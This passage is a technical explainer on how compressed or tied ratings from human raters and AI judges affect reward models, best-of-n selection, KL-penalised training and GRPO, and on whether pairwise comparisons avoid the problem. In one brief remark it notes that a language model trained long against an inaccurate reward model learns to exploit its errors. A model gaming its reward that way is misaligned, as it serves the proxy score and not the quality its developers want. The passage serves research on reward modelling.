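Telling the judge to ignore the note did not reliably fix the problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this warning on GPT-4.1 with one summarisation task. With the warning, high and low prior scores had the same effect, but any prior score still lowered the rating by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories and the note contained a wrong label.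 The note reduced accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but only to 74% with it. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt avoids the problem, where the workflow allows it.

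## What do compressed scores do to a reward model and to the model it trains?

Compressed scores can affect a chatbot only after a reward model learns from them and the developer uses its rewards to select responses or train the chatbot. Some kinds of compression disappear in these steps, while others persist or get worse.

### What the reward model learns

Under squared error, as shown earlier, the best reward for a response is the mean of its ratings. With unlimited raters, that mean would be $m(x,y)$, the average rating given the text. The law of total variance shows how widely such rewards spread:

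$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(m) + E[\text{Var}(s \mid x,y)]$$

The left side is the variance of the labels, $\text{Var}(m)$ is the variance of an ideal reward model's predictions, and the last term is the average variance among ratings of the same response. So the predictions vary less than the labels whenever raters disagree. In the earlier example of averaging, single scores had a variance of 1.3, of which 0.5 came from quality, so the standard deviation of ideal predictions would be 38% smaller than that of the labels. As with averaging, this narrowing removes only noise, so it isn't evidence that raters are biased.

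Random errors and systematic compression affect the reward model differently. Random errors mean that the model needs more ratings to learn the average, but they don't change it. If every rater moves halfway towards 3, more ratings only teach the model the compressed average more precisely. In symbols, if raters report $s = c + \lambda(q-c) + \varepsilon$ and the errors $\varepsilon$ average zero for every response, then

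$$m = c + \lambda(q-c)$$

The noise has gone and $\lambda$ remains.

Even unbiased raters produce compressed averages near the ends of the scale, as in the threshold model. An ideal regression reward model would learn exactly those averages.

Real reward models also give the same average reward to responses they can't distinguish, which loses information. They lose more information on some kinds of response than on others. A reward model that scores recipes well and proofs badly will spread its rewards for recipes widely and keep its rewards for proofs close to the average reward for proofs.

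A trained reward model can also break some ties. It outputs decimals and learns from thousands of responses, so even if two answers both got a 5, it may have learned that answers like the first get a 5 more often than answers like the second. Exact ties are mainly a problem when a developer uses an AI judge's scores directly as rewards.

### Choosing the best of several responses

The simplest kind of compression turns every reward $r$ into $ar + b$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The response with the highest $r$ also has the highest $ar + b$, so the developer keeps the same response whether $a$ is 0.5 or 0.01. Uneven compression doesn't change the choice either, if it preserves the order of the rewards. *What Makes a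 Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its rewards are.

Tied scores change which response is chosen. Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same score. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74, so most of the benefit of having a 0.90 response in the set is lost.

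That example comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had three responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. The paper measured true quality with a reference score from 0 to 1 that came with the dataset and is itself only a proxy.

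GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. The overall correlation is higher because 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, some of which had better responses than others. Knowing which prompts had better responses does not help a developer choose between four responses to the same prompt.

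GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on the 0–100 scale and tied 67% of the pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores. Picking the response it scored highest, with ties broken at random, achieved 21.0% of the gain that a perfect choice would have over a random one. This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. GPT-5 did much better when asked to compare two responses directly, so it could often detect differences that were missing from its scores.

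The scores were also noisy. Landesberg reports that when a response's reference score was 0.10 above its prompt's average, the judge's score was only about 0.018 above average, with both scales running from 0 to 1. Compression of that size would not affect the choice by itself. But together with the correlation of 0.27, it implies that the judge's scores within a prompt had about two-thirds of the spread of the reference scores, and that only about 7% of the variance in the judge's scores followed the reference. Multiplying the differences in the judge's scores by five or six to undo the compression would therefore mostly magnify noise.

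A smaller test on 500 of the prompts compared five judges.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's result shows that separate scores can work fairly well for selection. Recalibrating the five judges with curves that never reversed the order of two scores raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average. It lowered the share of the gain by only 0.3 percentage points, as expected if selection depends only on order.

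The choice of test responses can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main dataset, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. In a small pilot of only 24 prompts that was closer to reinforcement learning, with all four responses to a prompt coming from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the judge captured only 2.2% of the gain.

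These experiments measured selection by a fixed judge and involved no training, but they suggest a risk for regression reward models. If 74% of the variance in the labels lies between prompts, a reward model that predicts each prompt's average could reach a correlation of up to 0.86 with the labels while giving all four responses to a prompt the same reward.

### Training against a penalty

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the scale of the rewards matter. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the aim is to maximise

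$$E_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a reweighted version of the starting model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards shrink to $ar$, the exponent becomes $ar/\beta$, which is the same as $r/(\beta/a)$. Compression with $a = 0.5$ therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$.

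Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, A's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The trained model then writes A with odds of $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. If compression halves the difference in reward, the odds fall to $e$, about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. Halving $\beta$ as well restores the 88%. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by looking at results, or divides the rewards by their standard deviation before training, can remove the effect without knowing that the rewards were compressed.

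No single $\beta$ can correct compression that varies between prompts. In the earlier example of an unsure rater, $\lambda$ was 0.4 for a proof and 0.9 for a recipe. If a reward model learned those two rates, training would apply an effective penalty of $2.5\beta$ to proofs and $1.1\beta$ to recipes, so the language model would improve its recipes more readily. Dividing all the rewards by one standard deviation would not remove that imbalance. A ceiling has a similar effect, because each further improvement earns less reward while the penalty stays the same.

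Compression can also slow training down. Razin and colleagues study the reward variance for a prompt, which is the variance of the rewards over the responses that the current language model would write. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses, so compressing the rewards by $a$ multiplies it by $a^2$. When all the likely responses earn almost the same reward, making one of them more likely barely changes the average reward, and the gradient is close to zero. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

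$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the starting model's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Halving every difference raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6, and shrinking differences to a tenth raises it by about 4.6. In a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every response, the minimum is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the differences doubles it.

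The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Adam, the optimiser used in the paper's experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which should cancel much of the slowdown from uniform compression. Compression would still change the balance between the reward and the penalty. Multiplying the rewards by a large number is of limited use because developers estimate the gradient from a sample of responses. When reward variance is low, noise may dominate that estimate and grow with the multiplier. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards up didn't change the pattern of their results.

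Their main experiment, on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, comes closest to directly testing compression in training. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true rewards. To make a compressed version, they multiplied its rewards by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which kept the order of the responses to each prompt. They also trained five ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on preferences derived from the true rewards. These five models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. The researchers then put all the rewards on a common scale and used each reward model to train the language model.

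The compressed reward ranked responses perfectly, but training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. Its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the uncompressed true reward and 0.314 to 0.630 for the trained reward models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

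The language model learned more slowly at first from the true reward, even though that reward was uncompressed, than from a trained reward model with higher variance. That advantage may not last if the reward model is inaccurate, because with longer training the language model learns to exploit its errors, and the true reward levels off sooner and can fall.

Multiplying rewards by 0.001 compresses them far more than a rater does by turning 5s into 4s. On the half of the prompts with shrunken rewards, the penalty was a thousand times larger relative to the reward than on the other half, which nearly removed those prompts from training. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other factors and other shares of prompts. Their training method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other responses to a prompt but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so the factor had its full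 effect.

### Training on groups of responses

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, does divide by the spread. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Adding $b$ to every reward also raises the mean by $b$, so $b$ cancels. Multiplying every reward by $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by $a$, so $a$ also cancels unless the spread is as small as $\delta$. Because GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, it also removes compression that is uniform within prompts but differs between them.

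If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing from the group about which response is better. If a judge gave a 4 to 90% of responses regardless of the prompt, all the responses would tie in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight.

Partial ties cause a different problem. In the table, four responses have latent qualities between 3.4 and 4.4, and a judge rounds each to the nearest whole number.

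| Response | Quality | Advantage from quality | Score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 1.53 | 4 | 0.58 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.58 |
| C | 3.6 | −0.60 | 4 | 0.58 |
| D | 3.4 | −1.13 | 3 | −1.73 |

Response C is below the group's average, but the rounded scores give it the same encouragement as A. The difference of 0.2 between C and D becomes the only difference that counts. If C had a quality of 3.51 and D had 3.49, the scores and their advantages would be exactly the same. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of responses. Dividing by one less gives advantages of 0.5 and −1.5.)

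Standardising also can't rescue differences that have become smaller than the judge's random errors. Zheng and colleagues calculate the chance that a response one standard deviation from its group's true average gets an advantage with the correct sign. For a group of $G$ responses and bell-curve errors, it is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

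where SNR is the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. In a group of four whose true rewards have twice the spread of the errors, the chance is 99%. Halve the true differences but leave the errors unchanged, and it falls to 88%. Halve them again, and it is 72%. Compression that shrinks the errors along with the differences leaves the chance at 99%. The timing therefore matters: multiplying finished rewards by 0.5 does no harm under GRPO, but a judge that sees half the difference and then makes its usual random slips does.

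Crowded scores can even make a judge look reliable. When Zheng and colleagues reworded travel plans for groups of eight people without changing their content, the variance in the scores was 0.25 for poor plans and 1.10 for better ones. They attribute the lower variance to a floor effect, because the poor plans already scored near the bottom of the scale. If a check had measured only consistency across rewordings, the judge would have looked more reliable on the poor plans.

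Steadier scores also didn't guarantee better training in their experiments. When one judge scored medium and good plans for eight people, a rubric with fixed weights cut the variance across rewordings from 1.57 to 0.82. But a language model trained on rubric scores did slightly worse than one trained on direct overall scores, with 6.31 against 6.50 for how well its plans served the whole group. The rubric covered general qualities instead of each traveller's satisfaction, which may have made its scores less relevant.

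Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, examine what happens when a judge gives nearly everything the same score. They trained a language model to write reasoning for coding and mathematics problems, which a second, unchanging model then used to produce the answer. The reward was

$$R = 0.5X + 0.5\,m\,u$$

where $X$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, $m$ is a quality score for the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the increase in the second model's success rate when it can see the reasoning. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same score $c$, the expected reward is

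$$E[R] = 0.5(1+c)\,p - 0.5\,c\,p_0$$

Here $p$ is the second model's success rate with the reasoning, and $p_0$ is its success rate without the reasoning. Since $p_0$ is the same for the whole group, the reward ranks the reasoning only by $p$. GRPO removes the constant and the multiplier, so training proceeds as it would without the judge.

They also trained with a nearly constant judge, Qwen2.5-7B prompted with a rubric, which gave a perfect score in 573 of 600 logged cases. The resulting system solved about 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on correct answers. The judge's scores brought no improvement, which fits the calculation. With quality scores from a specially trained reward model, the figure was 54.9%. Crowding can't account for all of the difference of more than three points between the two judges, because the reward model had been trained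 on sound and flawed reasoning about the same problems and may have been a better judge.

Showing the judge a whole group of responses at once can spread its scores out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AffectOmni* while training a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. When their judge scored responses separately, more than 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale. When it compared four responses to the same question before scoring them, the standard deviation within a group, as a share of the mean, rose from 0.049 to 0.138. The wider spread matters more for their method than for standard GRPO, because their method subtracts the group's mean and only optionally divides by the spread.

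The researchers report that accuracy on one benchmark rose from 69.78% to 71.89% and credit the wider spread of scores. But the same two figures appear in their comparison of reward components, where the model that scored 69.78% was trained with one of two additional rewards and the model that scored 71.89% was trained with both. The improvement may therefore come from the extra reward. Wider spread also doesn't prove better judgement, because a judge told to differentiate will give different scores even to equally good responses.

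### Adding several rewards together

Compression that would be harmless in a single reward can change the ranking when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for brevity, while answer B scores 3 and 4. A has the higher total, 8 against 7. If the helpfulness scores move 60% of the way towards 3, A's helpfulness becomes 3.8 and B's stays at 3. B now has the higher total, 7 against 6.8, even though the helpfulness and brevity scores each still rank the answers correctly. Standardising the totals, as GRPO does, doesn't correct the ranking because it happens after the rewards are added.

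If reward $k$ has weight $w_k$ and compression $a_k$, its effective weight is $w_k a_k$. The combined reward for HelpSteer2 weighted helpfulness at 0.65 and coherence at 0.45, a ratio of 1.4. Human coherence scores had about half the spread of helpfulness scores. If the predicted scores had the same relative spread, a typical difference in helpfulness changed the combined reward about 2.9 times as much as a typical difference in coherence. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ichihara and colleagues that GRPO with several objectives tends to favour the rewards with higher variance.

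Standardising each reward before adding them restores the intended weights. But if the coherence scores are close together because nearly all the responses are coherent, standardising them would mostly amplify rating errors.

### What the training experiments leave open

None of these experiments trained a reward model on compressed ratings and then trained a language model against it. Razin and colleagues shrank a finished reward, and the other experiments changed how a judge produced scores during training. A more direct test would start with responses of known quality and create three sets of ratings for them, one accurate, one shrunk by a known amount and one rounded to five steps. Researchers would train a reward model on each set, then train the same language model against each reward model, once with the penalty fixed and once with it retuned.

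The derivations predict that uniform shrinkage would matter little after retuning $\beta$, or under GRPO, as long as the rating errors shrank too or there were enough ratings to average them out. This prediction doesn't extend to rounding, which can give different responses the same score. A reward model can recover some of the differences between tied responses from its other training examples. How many depends on the amount of data, the noise in the ratings and how well the model can tell the responses apart.

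## Do pairwise comparisons avoid the problem?

Ratings produce many ties because raters round each response's quality to a category before anyone compares the scores. In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges the difference directly, without deciding whether either response is a 4 or a 5.

### What cancels out

Suppose a rater pulls every score towards a centre $c$, keeps a share $\lambda$ of each difference, and also scores every response $b$ points too low. If this rater scores both A and B, the difference between the scores is

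$$s_A - s_B = \lambda(q_A - q_B) + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are random errors. The centre and the severity have cancelled. The compression $\lambda$ shrinks the difference but can't reverse it, so apart from errors, a rater who hardly uses the scale picks the same winner as one who uses all of it.

Subtracting two ratings by the same person also removes severity. The extra benefit of a comparison is that it avoids the rounding. With even thresholds, separate ratings of responses with qualities 2 and 3 usually tie, and if a developer breaks the ties at random, the better response wins 62% of the time. A rater who could compare the two raw impressions would pick it with probability

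$$\Phi\left(\frac{3-2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.76$$

because the errors in the two impressions combine to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. For qualities 0 and 1 the comparison is again right 76% of the time, but there ratings with random tie-breaks already reach 74%. Comparisons therefore help most near the ends of the scale and hardly at all in the middle.

Pairwise comparisons don't correct a rater's impressions, so they don't help if the rater's best guesses about quality are in the wrong order. The unsure rater described earlier, who scored an excellent proof below a good recipe, would make the same mistake with two answers to one prompt if one were much harder to judge.

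### What a comparison leaves out

A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones can get the same label, "A is better". The rewards learned from such labels have no fixed zero or range. The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave the responses in one benchmark rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, whereas the regression models' predictions mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. HelpSteer2-Preference therefore recommends regression for filtering training data. A developer can use a regression model to keep every response that scores above 3, but can use a Bradley-Terry model only to pick the best responses to each prompt.

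An ungraded comparison also doesn't record how far apart the responses are. A Bradley-Terry model infers the distance from how often judges agree. If a share $p$ of them prefer A, the best-fitting difference in reward is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0.41 when 60% prefer A and 2.94 when 95% do. Agreement is an imperfect stand-in for distance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so a trivial flaw can produce a large gap. A serious flaw that only a few raters notice produces a small one.

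Comparisons don't record how much better one outcome is than another, which can also change which behaviour looks best. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a study of training agents on comparisons alone, describes a choice between a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action loses 1.1 on average but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it.

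Ratings with a floor would not necessarily prevent this. If the safe action always gets a 4 on a five-point scale, and the risky one gets a 5 nine times out of ten and a 1 otherwise, the risky one averages 4.6 and still scores higher. The scale cannot record that the disaster is twenty times as large as the usual gain. Even with the true rewards, training with GRPO also led to the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

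### The middle of a graded comparison

Asking raters how much better one response is captures some of the distance between the two that a simple choice leaves out, but it also brings back a rating scale, now applied to the difference. Wang and colleagues used a form with three grades of preference in each direction and no "equal" option, which was meant to discourage noncommittal answers. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless.

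The results still bunched in the middle. In addition to the 22% of pairs that averaged out to zero, 33% came out as "slightly better". The other 45% showed a clearer preference. This isn't necessarily a bias, since many pairs of responses really are similar, and the instructions reserved "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste.

Central tendency does less harm in pairwise comparisons than in ratings of single responses. When a rater lowers a single response from a 5 to a 4, it may tie with one that deserved a 4. When a rater softens "much better" to "better" in a comparison, the winner stays the same, and only information about the size of the preference is lost. If the scale has no "equal" option, even the most cautious rater has to pick a winner.

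The comparisons also picked up differences that the ratings missed. In pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still settled on one as better 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons are finer than ratings. Part of the 45.5% is probably chance, because keeping only the three closest judgements can make random choices look unanimous. Some of the agreement may also come from the instruction to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal. The form made raters choose, but some wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equally good.

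Otherwise the two formats agreed closely. The graded preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But the same raters had scored both responses just before comparing them, so they may have made their comparison fit those scores.

### Training on the grades

A plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores the grades. Meta's margin loss subtracts the grade $m$ from the difference in rewards. Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

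$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}}) - m)$$

Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies by the grade instead:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}}))$$

The table shows each loss when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1.

| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
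| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The margin loss uses the grade as a distance and pushes the rewards of a "much better" pair at least 3 apart. The scaled loss uses it as a weight, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. If all raters' grades shrank by the same proportion, the scaled loss would shrink by that proportion, which is no more harmful than a lower learning rate, but the margin loss would push for smaller gaps between rewards. Both losses assume equal steps between grades, with "much better" counting exactly three times as much as "slightly better", unless the developer estimates the spacing from the data.

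In October 2024, Wang and colleagues used these losses in what they describe as the first head-to-head test of regression and Bradley-Terry reward models on matched data. They needed comparisons collected directly, because pairs derived from the ratings had trained noticeably weaker Bradley-Terry models in their early experiments. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the designated winner of a pair.

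| Training | From the Llama model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, and the 0.3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, since RewardBench has only 2,985 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. The plain loss's lower score fits this conclusion. The margin loss's result fits it less well, since that loss also used the grades but gained nothing overall.

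The model that scored 93.7 had learned from both ratings and comparisons, so its score suggests that the two kinds of data complement each other, not that comparisons are better. The models trained with the plain and margin losses did not improve on the regression model they started from. The experiment was also not perfectly even, because the regression model could learn from about 20,000 rated responses, while the Bradley-Terry models had 6,766 pairs after the researchers dropped the contested ones.

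The grades made almost no difference when the researchers trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

A larger study favoured regression much more strongly. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once with regression on HelpSteer2's ratings and once with Bradley-Terry on its comparisons. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, it scored 83.2, against 68.7 for Bradley-Terry.

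These gaps are too large to come only from the difference between rating and comparing. Many of the Bradley-Terry models scored between 55 and 60, where guessing would score about 50. One 10-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 with Bradley-Terry and 85.9 with regression, which looks more like failed training than a limit on what a model can learn from comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting. They used the plain loss, and trained for one pass over the comparisons but two over the ratings. They also used human comparisons to choose the weights for combining the regression models' five predicted scores, so those models did not rely on ratings alone. The study is good evidence that regression is easier to get working on a small dataset with a small model.

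### The same AI judge, scoring and comparing

Two tests from 2026 examined this question with AI judges, which let a researcher change the task while keeping the judge the same. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses that it had also scored separately from 0 to 100. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, even though the comparison prompt allowed them. GPT-5 also achieved more of the possible gain from choosing the better response, up from 21.1% to 61.2%.

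Much of the improvement came from pairs that the scores had left tied. In 3,662 of these pairs, one response had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

Landesberg warns that 500 of the pairs were easy controls that paired a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one. These pairs inflate the totals, so the difference between the formats is more informative than either figure alone. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four, and the results for four are mixed. On 3,741 prompts with four responses each, adding up the available comparisons raised the share of the gain from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons.

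When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, they did worse than scores. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% of the gain by scoring and 12.3% by comparing, on 100 prompts. GPT-5 captured 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing, on 40 prompts, and comparing used about twice as many tokens. This test is a weak basis for generalising, because the samples are small and GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times what it achieved by scoring on the main set of 5,000 prompts. It does show that an advantage in pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

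Yu tested two Gemini judges on descriptions of a spacecraft in a simulated moon-landing game. Each judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked them in groups, and compared some of them in pairs. The game supplied the right answers. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
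| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking descriptions but slightly less accurate at scoring them. Its scores crowded at the ends of the scale rather than in the middle, with 274 of 2,046 descriptions getting a 0 and 731 getting a 9. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. Ties don't explain the whole gap between scoring and ranking, because even when Flash's scores differed, they put the better description first only about 61% of the time, still below the accuracy of its rankings.

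All three formats were close to chance when the descriptions were nearly equal in quality. Comparing helped when a judge could see a difference that its scores didn't show. Overall accuracy was low partly because the game's rules give no bonus to a lander that is standing still with its engines firing slightly. The judges tended to count such a lander as safely down, which was a reasonable reading of the goal they had been given.

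Yu then trained a lander using only Flash-Lite's rankings, adding the requirement that it land on the left half of the pad. Before training, Flash-Lite had ranked a left landing above a right one 98% of the time, but in the first pilot experiment every attempt crashed. Early in training, nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions given to Flash-Lite left out the speeds that would have shown which was closer to a landing. With fuller descriptions, in each of five runs, at least 97% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons contained no errors. Flash-Lite's accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed at 53%.

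### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

If comparisons only measured the same judgement more precisely, they would break ties between ratings but rarely reverse them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected the two kinds of feedback independently. Human raters and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored a small chatbot's answers from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of the answers with "equal" as an option. The verdict implied by the ratings differed from the comparison in nearly 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

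| Outcome | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| A winner in the ratings, but an equal comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The ratings tied more often, as expected on a scale where about 80% of answers scored above 4. But people also called 30.9% of pairs equal when they compared them directly, so comparisons with an "equal" option still produce ties. GPT-3.5's figure was 47.1%, which includes pairs where its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

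The pairs with opposite winners are more troubling. When human ratings and human comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of pairs. In one example, raters marked an answer down for being dense and not following the instructions, while people who compared it with another answer preferred it for its density and found the other dull.

Much of the contradiction between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people, which also occurs when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time.

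Bansal and colleagues found some further evidence that the format matters. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often people preferred the chosen answers to those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the win rate was 33.9% for randomly chosen answers, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings improved the win rate by about 5 points and the one trained on comparisons by about 4. Each model beat the other under its own format, though with only 553 test prompts, the one-point difference under ratings could easily be chance. A developer who both collects comparisons and evaluates with them may overestimate how much the format has helped.

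Wang and colleagues cite two psychology studies that found similar differences in surveys about personal values. In 1985, Alwin and Krosnick found that ratings and rankings gave similar overall preferences but captured different aspects of them. In 2000, McCarty and Shrum found that forced-choice ranking separated people's preferences better than ratings did.

### Biases and forced choices

Comparisons can also amplify the biased preferences of AI judges, according to a 2025 paper by Jeong and colleagues that Landesberg cites. One possible reason is that rounding hides small biases as well as small differences in quality. Suppose a judge perceives the longer of two otherwise equal answers as 0.2 points better on a ten-point scale. If the judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, the answers will tie about 80% of the time, and with random tie-breaks the longer one will win about 60% of the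 time. In a direct comparison without random error, the longer one will win every time.

Response order can also bias pairwise comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have been fresher in raters' minds, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The numeric ratings favoured the second response by a similar amount, so the comparison format may not have caused the imbalance.

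AI judges can be far more sensitive to order. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three small judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, showing each pair in both orders and allowing ties. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B almost always named a winner too, but it chose the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Those 27 choices might reflect real differences in quality that the requirements didn't cover. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were exact copies of ordinary text.

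Making a judge more willing to call a tie can cause it to miss real differences. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named a winner in 26% of its verdicts on the equal pairs. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the model then also called many pairs equal when one answer met one more requirement than the other, so how often it chose the better answer in those pairs fell from 94% to 50%. The "equal" option is the midpoint of a comparison scale, and a cautious judge can overuse it just as a cautious rater overuses a 3.

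Making raters choose between two equally good responses does little harm if their choices are random. Half the labels will favour each response, and a Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving both the same reward, which is correct. A developer can also teach this directly by keeping ties in the data and training the model to predict a 50% chance that each response is preferred, as Yu does in one part of the method. In the moon-landing game, Yu corrupted about a quarter of the comparison labels. The final score fell only from 262 to 258 when the errors were mainly on near-ties, but it fell to 70 when they were spread evenly across all pairs. A preference for whichever option came first also did little damage, since the order was unrelated to the lander's actions. A preference for long answers would not cancel out, because a language model can learn to write longer answers.

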